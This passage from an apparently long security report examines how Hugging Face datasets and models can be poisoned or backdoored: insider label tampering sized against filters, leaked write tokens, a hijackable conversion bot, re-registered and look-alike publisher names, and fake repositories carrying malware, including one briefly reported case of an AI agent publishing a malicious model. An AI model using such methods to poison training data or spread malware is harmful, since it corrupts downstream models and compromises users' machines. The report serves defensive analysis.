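Most of the people in these cases seem to have had ordinary reasons. By ByteDance's account, the intern resented how the team divided its resources, and the Beijing engineer wanted free storage. The xAI employee who made the February edit apparently thought it was an improvement. Only the XZ attacker was patient enough to suggest an organisation with a long-term plan. Many security researchers suspect a government, but nobody has publicly proved it.

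Banerjee and Aarne define insider threats as employees who work for a foreign intelligence service, act on an ideology or have a personal grievance. They rate an attack by such people as moderately likely, but less likely than one by a government acting from outside. They reason that insiders' access and knowledge make success easier, but the risk of prosecution deters them. However, they also point out that American courts have not tested whether the main anti-hacking statute covers employees who subvert a model through access they are entitled to. A volunteer who poisons a dataset under his own account could presumably also argue that his access was authorised.

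They mostly dismiss money as a motive. A criminal could in theory train a model to favour certain shares, buy them and wait for traders to follow its advice. But the criminal couldn't predict how much traders would rely on the model, and ransomware pays better for less work.

In their analysis, senior and junior insiders pose different risks. An executive can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A junior researcher has less authority but works directly with the data and attracts less attention. In a Hub organisation, one person often holds both positions, since the admin of a small research group may also be the student who uploads the files.

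An insider's knowledge may be as useful to an attacker as the insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne give an example in which a company's filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text before training. If 250 poisoned documents have to survive, an outsider who can't see how the filter works must plant about 250,000. An employee who can study the filter might write documents that pass it, and so need little more than 250. The example assumes that the figure of 250, which comes from Souly and colleagues, still holds for a model with 5 trillion parameters, which nobody has shown.

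They worry about post-training data, such as fine-tuning examples, partly because of this kind of knowledge. Most of this data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. They also think companies probably check it less carefully than internet text, because companies expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

The maintainer of a public dataset falls between an insider and an outsider. He has complete control over the data under his namespace, like an employee, but he can't see what a company does with it after downloading it. His attack will be weak if the company filters heavily or samples only a small part of the data, but much stronger if a small team downloads a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples and uses all of it unfiltered.

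Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a standard for the reports that AI companies must write about models they use internally, under laws in California and New York and under the EU's code of practice. For each threat, they ask whether someone has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. They say that sabotage by an insider can include poisoning the artificial training data that a company generates for its next model.

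They consider only harm that insiders do through a company's internal models, so an employee who edits the labels in a shared dataset falls outside their scope. Their separation of means, motive and opportunity still applies to datasets. Almost anyone with the write role has the means to change 250 labels, so a dataset's safety has to depend on motive and opportunity.

### The controls they propose

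To limit opportunity, Banerjee and Aarne want companies to restrict who may modify a dataset and require more than one person to authorise each change. Companies would keep training data in storage where nobody can overwrite files, and regularly recompute the files' hashes to check for changes. They would also log every filter and transformation applied to the data, so that investigators could later work out where the data was poisoned.

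They aim two of their proposals at insiders who know too much. They suggest that companies split the work on data filters among several teams, so that no single employee understands the whole system. They concede that this slows the work down, may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few people who still see everything. They also suggest that companies plant known bad samples in their data to check that the filters still catch them. If the samples get through, somebody may have weakened the filter.

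Delaney and colleagues put more weight on people. They ask companies to report how they vet candidates for sensitive jobs, how many employees have each level of access and how many they have flagged as a concern. They also want a record of every breach of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm, which would have included the xAI edit in February. They ask whether employees pressured by outsiders can report it confidentially. An engineer being blackmailed by a foreign agency may be more willing to do that than to tell a manager.

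They recommend giving regulators the details of the monitoring in confidence, since a malicious employee could use a published description to avoid it. Even so, they don't expect vetting to catch every foreign agent. They quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic acknowledges that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

If a large AI company can't stop trusted developers from causing harm, a volunteer project is unlikely to do so by the same means. Nobody runs background checks on volunteers who correct labels, and a project with one active maintainer has no second person to approve changes. Collin could have refused to share control of XZ Utils, but he needed the help and Jia Tan had done good work. Refusing all such offers would leave many datasets without maintainers. Volunteer projects can still benefit from some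 technical controls, such as regular hash checks and independent copies, because users can apply them without the maintainer's cooperation.

### Whether the threat is mostly hypothetical

A sceptic can fairly object that nobody has caught an insider making this kind of attack. The known insiders wanted computing power, had a grudge or wanted to make a political point, and they found quicker ways to act than waiting for someone to train a model. Banerjee and Aarne concede that governments are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging models while AI is not yet central to weapons development. Outsiders can also put poisoned text on the internet, as Pliny did, which makes the trouble and legal risk of becoming an insider harder to justify.

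The usual reply is that successful attacks would be hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne note that a security tool can flag a changed line of code, but poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious sign in the finished system. Few cases would then be known even if attacks were common.

The reply is right about single attacks but weaker when applied to many. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of becoming public, through a clumsy commit, a suspicious user or a colleague who talks. The chance that none had become public would be 60% after ten attempts, but only about 0.6% after 100. The absence of known cases is therefore very weak evidence about whether a handful of skilled insiders have succeeded, but it does suggest that insider poisoning is not widespread. If the chance of discovery were only 1% per attempt, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 attempts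 stayed unknown.

Nobody knows the real figure, and neither side can settle the argument without it, but companies and researchers could estimate it by experiment. Banerjee and Aarne propose that specialist firms, given various levels of inside access, try to poison models on isolated copies of a company's training systems while its defenders try to stop them. A similar exercise for a public dataset would be cheap. A research group could alter 250 rows in a private copy, give it to several teams that believe they are receiving a routine update, and count how many notice before they train.

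## Leaked write tokens and a hijacked conversion service

Jia Tan spent more than a year earning permission to change XZ Utils. An outsider can skip that work by obtaining a credential that already has permission to make changes. In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched public code for Hugging Face tokens and found 1,681 that still worked. In February 2024, another security company, HiddenLayer, explained how an attacker could take over a Hugging Face bot whose changes maintainers routinely accepted. Neither company reported altering an existing dataset or anyone else's model, or finding that somebody else had done so.

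### Tokens in public code

A script that uploads a dataset needs a write token, and the quickest way to supply one is to paste it into the code. If the developer later publishes the code, they publish the token too. Deleting the line afterwards leaves the token in the project's history, and even deleting a whole copy of the project may not remove it. *Exposure Report*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork that gave access to about 1,000 private models at an unnamed AI company.

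In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) describes how the Lasso team used the search pages of GitHub and Hugging Face to find exposed API tokens. The tokens follow a recognisable pattern, so an ordinary text search can find them. GitHub limited how many results it displayed, which slowed the team but didn't stop it.

A string that looks like a token may be a made-up example or a token that its owner has cancelled. To check, the team submitted each string to a Hugging Face function that identifies a token's owner. For a live token, the function returned the owner's name, email address and organisations, along with the token's permissions. The team could then list the models and datasets each token could access. Legitimate programs need this function, but a thief could also use it to pick the valuable tokens out of a long list.

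Of the 1,681 live tokens, 655 (39%) had write permission. Only 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories, but they gave the team full read and write access to the namespaces behind Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience Workshop's Bloom. The team reached the accounts of 723 organisations in all, including Google and Microsoft, though many of the tokens it used presumably allowed only reading.

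To prove the access was real, the researchers created a model repository named "test" in Meta's namespace. They did not change Meta's own files, but a visitor would have had no reason to doubt that the new repository was Meta's.

The team also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Lanyado warned that an attacker could have poisoned these datasets and compromised models trained on them. The study showed that attackers could have gained access, but not that anyone had tampered with the data. It doesn't report whether anyone checked the datasets' histories for unexplained commits, so it can't rule out that an attacker had found one of the tokens first.

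Lasso told the owners and Hugging Face about the leak. Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many others cancelled their tokens the same day. Cancelling worked well once the owners were told, but they presumably hadn't known about the leak before then. Lanyado criticised Hugging Face for not actively protecting users whose tokens had leaked, and recommended that it search for exposed tokens and cancel them, as GitHub already did with its own.

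The researchers also tested older tokens that belonged to organisations instead of people. Hugging Face had announced their retirement, and its Python library refused to accept them. But that check ran on the user's machine, where anyone could remove it. When the researchers edited it, they found that Hugging Face's servers still accepted the tokens for reading, and they downloaded a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face then blocked the tokens on its servers.

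### Tokens in the platform's own storage

Platforms advise developers to keep tokens out of their code and put them in a secret store, a protected list of settings that an application can read while it runs. Hugging Face offers one in Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, published around the beginning of June 2024, the company said it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that the intruder could have read some of the stored secrets. These may have included the tokens of developers who had followed the advice.

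Hugging Face revoked some tokens, emailed their owners and recommended that users replace any key they had stored. It also brought in outside investigators and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities. It did not say how many people were affected, as TechTarget noted at the time, or whether any of the exposed tokens could write to a dataset. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), the disclosure shows that the company treated the stored credentials as potentially exposed, but not that an intruder took or misused all of them.

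A secret can also leave the store without an intruder. For *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope, between September 2024 and December 2025. They flagged 936 whose publicly readable runtime logs might contain credentials even though the developers had followed the official instructions for handling secrets. They checked a sample by hand and confirmed many leaks. Developers typically think of the log as a private place for error messages, so a program that prints its settings at startup can publish a token that never appeared in the code.

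### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Over 130,000 of them were Hugging Face keys, about the same as in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that such counts depend on what the detectors cover and how they treat duplicates. Some detected secrets may also no longer work, so the 130,000 is not comparable with Lasso's 1,681, which counted only working tokens.

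GitGuardian's figures on how long secrets stay valid are more worrying. Of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, so owners cancelled fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials during that year. These figures cover credentials of all kinds, and the rate for Hugging Face tokens could be higher or lower.

Thieves can also take tokens directly from developers' machines. An attack called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages that searched each computer for secrets during installation. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 affected machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would usually leave several behind.

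Most of the affected machines (59%) were build servers rather than personal computers, and GitHub tokens were the most common kind of valid secret. A thief with a GitHub token may be able to edit the script that publishes a dataset without needing a Hugging Face token. Malware can also come from the Hub. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake repository that installed a program that steals credentials.

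### Scope, expiry and revocation

Hugging Face has responded mainly by reducing what a stolen token can do. In its 2024 disclosure, it said that fine-grained tokens were now the default and that it planned to retire the older read and write tokens "in the near future". Its documentation still offered the older tokens in August 2026.

The newer, fine-grained tokens aren't always narrow either. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduced ready-made sets of permissions, including one called "Full Access". Members of an organisation that accepts only fine-grained tokens could still create very broad ones.

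Organisations on paid plans can have an administrator approve each token before it works on their repositories. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* explains that the system automatically approves tokens created by administrators, which exempts the accounts with the most power from review. An administrator who pastes a token into public code exposes the whole organisation, and no colleague has checked what that token allows.

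Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, a personal token works until someone cancels it. Under the scheme Hugging Face introduced in June 2026, an automated script gets a token that lasts one hour and can write to only one repository. Such a token would almost certainly have expired by the time Lasso found it in old code. It would still be useful to malware running on the build server while it was valid, since changing 250 labels takes much less than an hour.

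Hugging Face's *Changelog* describes passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint, face scan or security key instead of a password. Passkeys make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop a script that already has a valid token, because the script doesn't go through the sign-in page.

Revocation has become easier since 2023. Anyone can cancel a leaked token through the public interface, which disables it everywhere at once. The finder doesn't have to test the token or track down its owner, as Lasso did. Hugging Face also gives the same reply whether or not the submitted token exists, so a thief can't use the interface to check which tokens still work. On the more expensive Enterprise plan, an organisation's administrator can revoke a member's token, but this only blocks it from that organisation's repositories. If the member has write access to another lab's datasets, the thief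 can still change those.

Revoking a token doesn't undo the commits a thief has already made with it. The owner still needs to compare the dataset with a revision from before the leak, so they must find out when the token first became public. If the token was in a notebook for two years before anyone reported it, the last revision the owner can trust may be two years old.

### The Safetensors conversion service

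The second case concerned models. Most models on Hugging Face then used a file format called Pickle, which can contain code that runs when somebody opens the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, that stores only the model's numbers. To help people switch, it ran a conversion service in a Space. A user entered the name of a repository, and the service downloaded the old file, converted it and opened a pull request from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone could request a conversion of anyone else's public repository.

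The service, which was meant to make models safer, had to open the old file to convert it. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that an attacker could therefore take control of the service by submitting a model containing harmful code. The bot's token was in the same environment, so the attacker could use it to send pull requests containing any files, under the bot's name, to any repository on the site.

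A maintainer still had to merge the bot's pull requests. But maintainers had little reason to refuse a security improvement from an official Hugging Face account, and they couldn't judge it by looking at the files, because a model is a long series of numbers. The replacement model could perform worse than the original or contain a backdoor.

An attacker could also stay inside the service and alter every model that other people submitted. A maintainer might have requested the conversion and would be expecting the result. To convert a private repository, owners had to give the service their own token, which the attacker could copy. That would be worse than controlling the bot, because the attacker could do whatever the token allowed, possibly including changing datasets, without waiting for anyone to merge a pull request.

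HiddenLayer tested some of these steps on the real service and stopped before others:

| Step | What HiddenLayer did |
|---|---|
| Run its own code by submitting a model | Did this on the real service |
| Contact an outside server from the service | Did this on the real service |
| Copy the bot's token | Did not attempt it |
| Send a false pull request to another publisher | Did not attempt it |
| Leave altered code in place for later users | Did this only in a test application of its own |

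The first two steps make the rest of the attack plausible, because the token was accessible and the service could send it elsewhere. The last step is less certain, since the real service might have restarted or behaved differently from the imitation.

One safeguard failed during the tests. The service compared the sizes of the old and new files and stopped if they differed by more than 1%, but HiddenLayer's code ran as soon as the service opened the old file, before the comparison, and could replace the check with something harmless. Lasso found the same weakness in the Python library, where the check also ran in a place that the attacker controlled.

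Hugging Face had some warning 11 months earlier, when Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors software, listed the conversion program as vulnerable to this kind of takeover. The program also displayed a safety warning to anyone who ran it from the command line. The danger was probably tolerable for someone converting one file on a private machine, but the public service accepted files from strangers and held a trusted bot's token.

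Maintainers had widely accepted the bot's changes. HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot but doesn't say how many were merged. Google and Microsoft had both accepted some. HiddenLayer found that, among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with a merged change from the bot had a combined 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. On one popular Google image model, the bot's pull request was the only one the company had accepted. Google had rejected another that would have changed the documentation, the part of a repository that reviewers can easily read.

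HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model and did not identify a compromised model anywhere else. It reasonably advised maintainers to check their repositories in case someone had used the weakness before, but that possibility alone isn't evidence of an attack.

It is also unclear what Hugging Face fixed, because HiddenLayer's article doesn't describe a repair. HiddenLayer says it contacted the company before publication so that it could shut down the service or add safeguards. Gu and colleagues later found that applications on all three platforms in their study could handle different users' requests in the same environment and connect to outside servers. They did not find similar problems between separate applications. Their results don't show that the conversion service is still vulnerable, but a developer who builds a similar service in a Space has to provide much of the isolation.

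### Bots that reformat or clean datasets

Publishers use bots on datasets too, for example to convert tables to a faster format, remove duplicate rows or repair damaged text. An attacker usually couldn't take over such a bot the way HiddenLayer described, because a plain table doesn't run code when a program opens it. But some research datasets use Pickle files, which can run code when opened, and an attacker could still steal the bot's token or change its code.

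A pull request from a trusted conversion bot could include the 250 altered labels from the film-review example in a file converted to a new format. Converting a file changes its hash anyway, so the maintainer would not take a different hash as a warning.

A format conversion should not change any values in the table, so comparing the two files row by row would reveal the tampering. Even one changed label would be a reason to reject the pull request.

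Cleaning is harder to check because the bot is supposed to change the data. If a bot proposes to remove 3,000 duplicate reviews, an attacker could include among them 250 negative reviews of a particular actor's films that have no duplicates. The total would look right, so the maintainer would have to check that every deleted review still had a copy in the dataset. For a simple rule like this one, the maintainer could run the same cleaning program on a separate machine and compare the results. If the bot uses a language model to decide which reviews are poor, two runs might differ even without tampering, so the comparison would be much less useful for detecting an attack.

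Publishers can also limit the damage a bot could do. HiddenLayer argues that a service like this shouldn't run untrusted code in the same application as its important work. A safer design would convert the file in an environment that has no token, then pass the result to a separate program that checks it and opens the pull request. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced accounts for automated work. These accounts belong to an Enterprise organisation and accept only fine-grained tokens, so a lab could use one to restrict its cleaning bot to a single dataset. This would not work for a bot like SFconvertbot, which had to send pull requests to publishers across the site.

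### Genuine names in the repository's log

A thief who used one of the tokens Lasso found would have left a real maintainer's name in the log, as in the film-review example. The entry would have correctly recorded that the Hub received a valid token belonging to that maintainer, but not that someone else had used it.

Hugging Face said in 2024 that removing the old organisation tokens had improved traceability, since a change can now be traced to a particular user. Under the scheme for automated publishing, a commit appears under a special system user with a reference to the outside service that requested it, so an investigator can see which script published the data. But if someone has edited that script, its new commits may look just like the earlier ones.

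A hijacked bot would leave an even more convincing record, with a pull request from an official account and a merge by a real maintainer. Asking the maintainer might expose a stolen personal token, because he would say he hadn't made the commit, but he would truthfully say he had approved the bot's pull request. Hugging Face's access records might not help either. If the attacker had altered the conversion service without taking the token elsewhere, those records would show the real bot using its own token from its usual server.

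## Re-registered and look-alike publisher names

An attacker without a stolen token can sometimes get a trusted publisher's name by registering it. After someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name and get every address that begins with it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used this method to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Their tests, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse*, used models rather than datasets.

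Other attackers publish a fake at an address that resembles the real one. Two such fakes, also models rather than datasets, appeared on Hugging Face in 2026 and showed about 28,000 and 244,000 downloads.

### How an old address comes to deliver new files

In the simplest case, a publisher deletes its account and the files disappear with it. Code that requests them gets an error. Later someone else registers the name, creates a repository with the same title and uploads different files. The old address works again, and any program that still uses it downloads the new files.

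The error gives users some warning. A team that retrains every week would notice the missing data and probably switch to another source. The attack is more likely to affect code that runs a few times a year, or a beginner following an old tutorial, because neither would have seen the error. If someone new registered the name within hours, users would have almost no time to notice the error.

Users get no warning if the publisher first moved its work to another account. When an owner renames or transfers a repository on Hugging Face, the Hub redirects requests from the old address to the new one so that existing code keeps working. According to Saraf and Balassiano, the redirect still works after the old account is deleted, but if someone else re-registers the account name and creates a repository at the old address, the Hub delivers that repository instead.

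Suppose the university lab from the film-review example joins a larger institute. It transfers its 200,000 reviews to the institute's namespace and closes its old account. Team A still loads the data from the old address and retrains as usual for a year without noticing the move. A stranger then registers the lab's old name and publishes a copy of the reviews with 250 labels changed. Team A's next training run uses the stranger's copy. The institute's dataset is unchanged, so its maintainers would find nothing wrong if they checked it.

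Team B's code also specifies the March commit hash. The stranger's repository would normally have no such commit, so the download would fail. If the stranger had saved and uploaded the dataset's full history, Team B would receive the original March files, because a commit hash identifies one exact set of contents. Pinning protects Team B in both cases, as long as nobody removes the hash.

### Tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

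Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, has a catalogue that lets customers deploy Hugging Face models on Google's servers in a few steps. A green tick marks the models that Google has verified as deployable. Saraf and Balassiano searched the catalogue for models whose authors no longer had a Hugging Face account, and found several that still had the tick. Google had checked that these models could run on its platform, but not that the original publisher still held the name.

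The researchers registered one of the missing authors' names and created a model with the old title, adding code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, a closed-off environment with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. The replacement had no likes on Hugging Face, which might have puzzled a visitor to its page, but this made no difference because Google's software fetched the model by name.

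The researchers repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which also offers models from Hugging Face. They obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs a model for a customer, which gave them initial access to that customer's environment. They later removed the harmful code from both models.

Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub for programs that download models from Hugging Face by name. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, referred to names that anyone could register. Some were already broken because the model was gone. Others still worked through a redirect, so their users had no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers also found such names in documentation, example notebooks and default settings. Kaggle's catalogue included several affected models, so a user could receive a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face. The researchers did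 not report any criminal use of the method.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and blocks customers from deploying them. This covers the case in the test, where the account was already gone. The scan might miss a name that somebody re-registers within hours of its deletion, because the account would exist again by the next scan.

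The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face but don't mention a fix by either. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* likewise describes a change only at Google. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced a new rule about old names since then.

### Whether datasets are exposed

Datasets are almost certainly exposed in the same way, although nobody seems to have published a test. On the Hub, one account name covers both models and datasets. For example, the dataset `openai/gdpval` and the model `openai/privacy-filter` are both under `openai`. Anyone who registers an available name can therefore publish datasets under it as easily as models.

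The tools for managing repositories also treat models and datasets alike. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes the same functions for both, with a setting for the repository type. HfHub, a separate program that connects to the Hub, has one set of commands to create, delete and move either type. There is no obvious reason for the Hub to handle redirects differently for datasets, though it could. A researcher could settle the question in an afternoon with two test accounts and a made-up dataset.

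Saraf and Balassiano got into the cloud platforms because their models ran code. By contrast, a newcomer who replaced a dataset of film reviews could only change what other people's models learn, which is less dramatic but also less likely to attract attention. Google's daily scan wouldn't catch this, because it covers models in Google's catalogue, not training scripts that load datasets directly from the Hub.

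Making a convincing replacement would be easy. Hugging Face has a button for duplicating a public repository under another account, and copies of a popular dataset probably remain elsewhere after the original has gone. Duplicating a dataset on the site squashes its history, so the copy starts with a single recent commit. A user who knew that the lab had published reviews for years might find that odd, but legitimate copies look the same, and code that loads the data by name doesn't check how old the dataset's history is.

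Nobody appears to have counted the datasets at risk. Researchers could do so by collecting the dataset addresses that appear in public code and checking which of the publishers' accounts still exist, as Saraf and Balassiano did for models.

### Keeping old names away from strangers

A publisher can prevent the problem by keeping its old account after a transfer, even if the account is empty, because nobody else can register a name that is in use. This is harder to recommend on GitHub, which prohibits holding account names inactively for future use and may remove or rename such accounts without notice. A lab that kept an empty account only to protect old links could arguably be breaking that rule.

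People sometimes have good reasons to reuse a name, so a platform that never released old names would block some harmless changes. On Hugging Face's forum, MaxwellMeyer wanted to transfer his personal account's name to an organisation account, but he had already used the one name change the site allowed. A staff member renamed his personal account and told him that the organisation could now take the old name.

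A narrower rule would release the account name but block reuse of particular old repository addresses. GitHub does this for any repository that people cloned more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed the account. A similar rule on Hugging Face would let an organisation take over a free name while stopping a stranger from recreating a dataset that thousands of programs still request.

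Another option is to let old addresses fail. GitHub redirects most requests for a renamed repository, but not requests for actions, which are small programs that other projects run automatically. Projects that still use a renamed action's old address stop with an error. This is inconvenient, but it forces someone to find the new address while the old one is still harmless. A dataset repository could reduce the disruption by redirecting with a visible warning for a few months before returning an error.

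Users can protect themselves without waiting for platforms to act. Besides pinning, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a private copy of any model that matters and searching code, including comments and default settings, for names that strangers could register. A team can check its datasets for the same signs. It is a warning sign if the account in an address no longer exists, even when the address still redirects to another account. Most teams probably use few enough datasets to check them all in an hour.

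### A company account that the company didn't own

A look-alike name, unlike a re-registered one, catches only people who choose the wrong address.

| | Re-registered name | Look-alike name |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The one that users already have | A new one that resembles it |
| People affected | Anyone whose code still uses the address | Anyone who mistakes the fake for the original |
| Persuasion needed | None | A plausible name, description or reputation |
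| Effect of pinning | Keeps out the newcomer's changes | None, if the user pins the fake |

The victims of a look-alike may upload files as well as download them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records an exercise known as organization confusion. A security researcher registered an organisation account on Hugging Face in a company's name, without the company's involvement. Employees found the account, mistook it for the official one, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change all of them.

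The researcher then put a hidden remote-access program into one of the models and uploaded it again. The model still worked normally, so a colleague who loaded it would have had little reason to suspect anything. In a separate demonstration, the researcher used a free editing tool to insert false information into a version of Meta's Llama 2. The exercise didn't involve changing a dataset.

Employees who made the same mistake with training data would give the attacker both the data and control of it. As the false account's owner, the attacker would have the admin role and could change any label. The employees would later download the data from what they believed was their company's namespace. This form of credential spoofing is unusual because the attacker's permissions are genuine and only the account's identity is false. A company can prevent it by registering its own name first or by telling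 staff which account is official.

Many companies haven't registered their own names on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes accounts that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson and other companies without permission. The security company found them while scanning more than 500,000 models on the site. Several of the accounts hosted models with harmful code. One model, supposedly from the retailer Alshaya Group, would have stolen an API key from anyone who loaded it.

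### Open-OSS/privacy-filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake that appeared soon afterwards. The genuine model was at `openai/privacy-filter` and the fake was at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. "OSS" commonly stands for open-source software, so `Open-OSS` could easily pass for an OpenAI account for free releases.

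The fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and kept a link to a genuine OpenAI document. It differed mainly in its instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a program in it. HiddenLayer found that this program first displayed false training output to look like a real model starting up. It then fetched software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. The step that fetched the malware had a name suggesting it checked the files for tampering.

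The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending projects, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user who had published six repositories with nearly the same harmful program.

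There is strong evidence that most of the likes were fake. HiddenLayer's evidence about the downloads is less direct, but an unknown account would be very unlikely to attract that many real users in its first day, and a script can download the same files repeatedly. Fadilpašić nevertheless wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. Even a real download could lead to theft only on Windows, and only after the user started the program. Nobody has published a reliable count of victims.

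HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. The danger to datasets was indirect. If a dataset maintainer had run the fake on a Windows machine, a thief could have stolen the browser session that kept them signed in to a publishing account and used it to change real datasets. HiddenLayer warns that stolen sessions can be used to get around multi-factor sign-in. There is no report that any datasets were changed this way.

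### Fake Qwen2 models

The company Pluto Security described another campaign in October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarised its findings for the Russian news site SecurityLab. He reports that Pluto found 31 harmful repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attackers presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They targeted people who run models on GPU servers, and their software used those servers to mine cryptocurrency. Some versions of the software also gave the attackers remote access.

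The most popular fake was `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, which contained no model. Its namespace did not resemble Alibaba's, so anyone who checked the publisher would have seen an unfamiliar name. The attackers seem to have relied on people searching for a small Qwen2 and taking what they found. Dataset users can make the same mistake, because a familiar title such as `glue` does not show who uploaded a particular copy.

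That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Antipov repeats the researchers' warning that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. The attacker's income is better evidence that there were real victims. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Pluto also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

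Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the fake. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the harmful part was an ordinary-looking Python program that users had to allow to run. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate fake from March that was downloaded 108 times in three days. The completed scans had found no problem with it, and others were still queued.

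Hugging Face and ModelScope took down the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. At the time of Antipov's article, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still online.

Automation may make such campaigns even easier to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a fake Llama model in November and infected its own machine with it 14 seconds after uploading. Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published another harmful model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

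### Malware instead of altered data

All of these 2026 look-alikes delivered malware, and none of the reports describes a copied dataset with changed labels. The reports are evidence that people can be fooled about who published something, but not that anyone has used such a mistake to poison a model. The attackers' choice of malware fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that poisoning is a poor way to make money, since stolen passwords and mining can pay within days.

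As in the XZ case, running code also left traces that researchers could follow. HiddenLayer linked Open-OSS to the six other repositories because their programs fetched instructions from the same web address. The companies that found these fakes were looking for harmful code, so they would probably have missed an altered copy of a dataset published under an unknown name in 2026.

The malware cases include a delayed attack that would work equally well with data. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models that carried a hidden Windows program from the start but had no instruction to launch it until an update on 26 November. Similarly, the owner of a look-alike dataset could publish an exact copy of the original, wait for people to examine and adopt it, and then change the labels. Users who had pinned the exact copy would be safe from the later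 change even though they had chosen the wrong publisher.

### Badges, downloads and likes

Jiang and colleagues found that practitioners tend to trust popular models, and the Open-OSS case shows how badly this can go wrong. Popularity built up over several years is probably harder to imitate than an 18-hour burst, but a user who sees only a total can't tell the two apart.

Likes and stars are just as easy to produce in bulk. In late November 2026, attackers advertised fake game cheats through thousands of pages on Hugging Face and GitHub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the attackers' accounts gave one another about 340,000 GitHub stars, roughly 200 per repository. An old account isn't much reassurance either. Most of the Hugging Face accounts were about a year old, although the attackers created all their pages on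 one day.

A verified badge is better evidence, because the organisation must prove it controls a web domain. A stranger who re-registered the lab's old name couldn't pass the check for the university's domain. However, `load_dataset` doesn't check for a badge before downloading, so Team A would receive the stranger's file anyway. The badge helps only people who visit the page and know to expect it.

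If the platform checks only that an organisation controls some domain, an attacker could buy a domain that matches the look-alike name and get a badge for it. Visitors would then need to check which domain the badge refers to and know that it isn't OpenAI's. A badge also doesn't show whether the data is sound, since a malicious employee would publish under the real organisation's verified name.

Users can avoid most look-alikes by starting from the publisher's own website or paper and following its link to the dataset. The Open-OSS fake linked to a real OpenAI document, which anyone can do, but its creators couldn't make OpenAI's website link to the fake. Following the publisher's link doesn't help with a re-registered name, because a link in an old paper leads to the new owner's files. The publisher's website can also change hands if its owner lets the domain expire.

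## Expired web domains behind lists of training images

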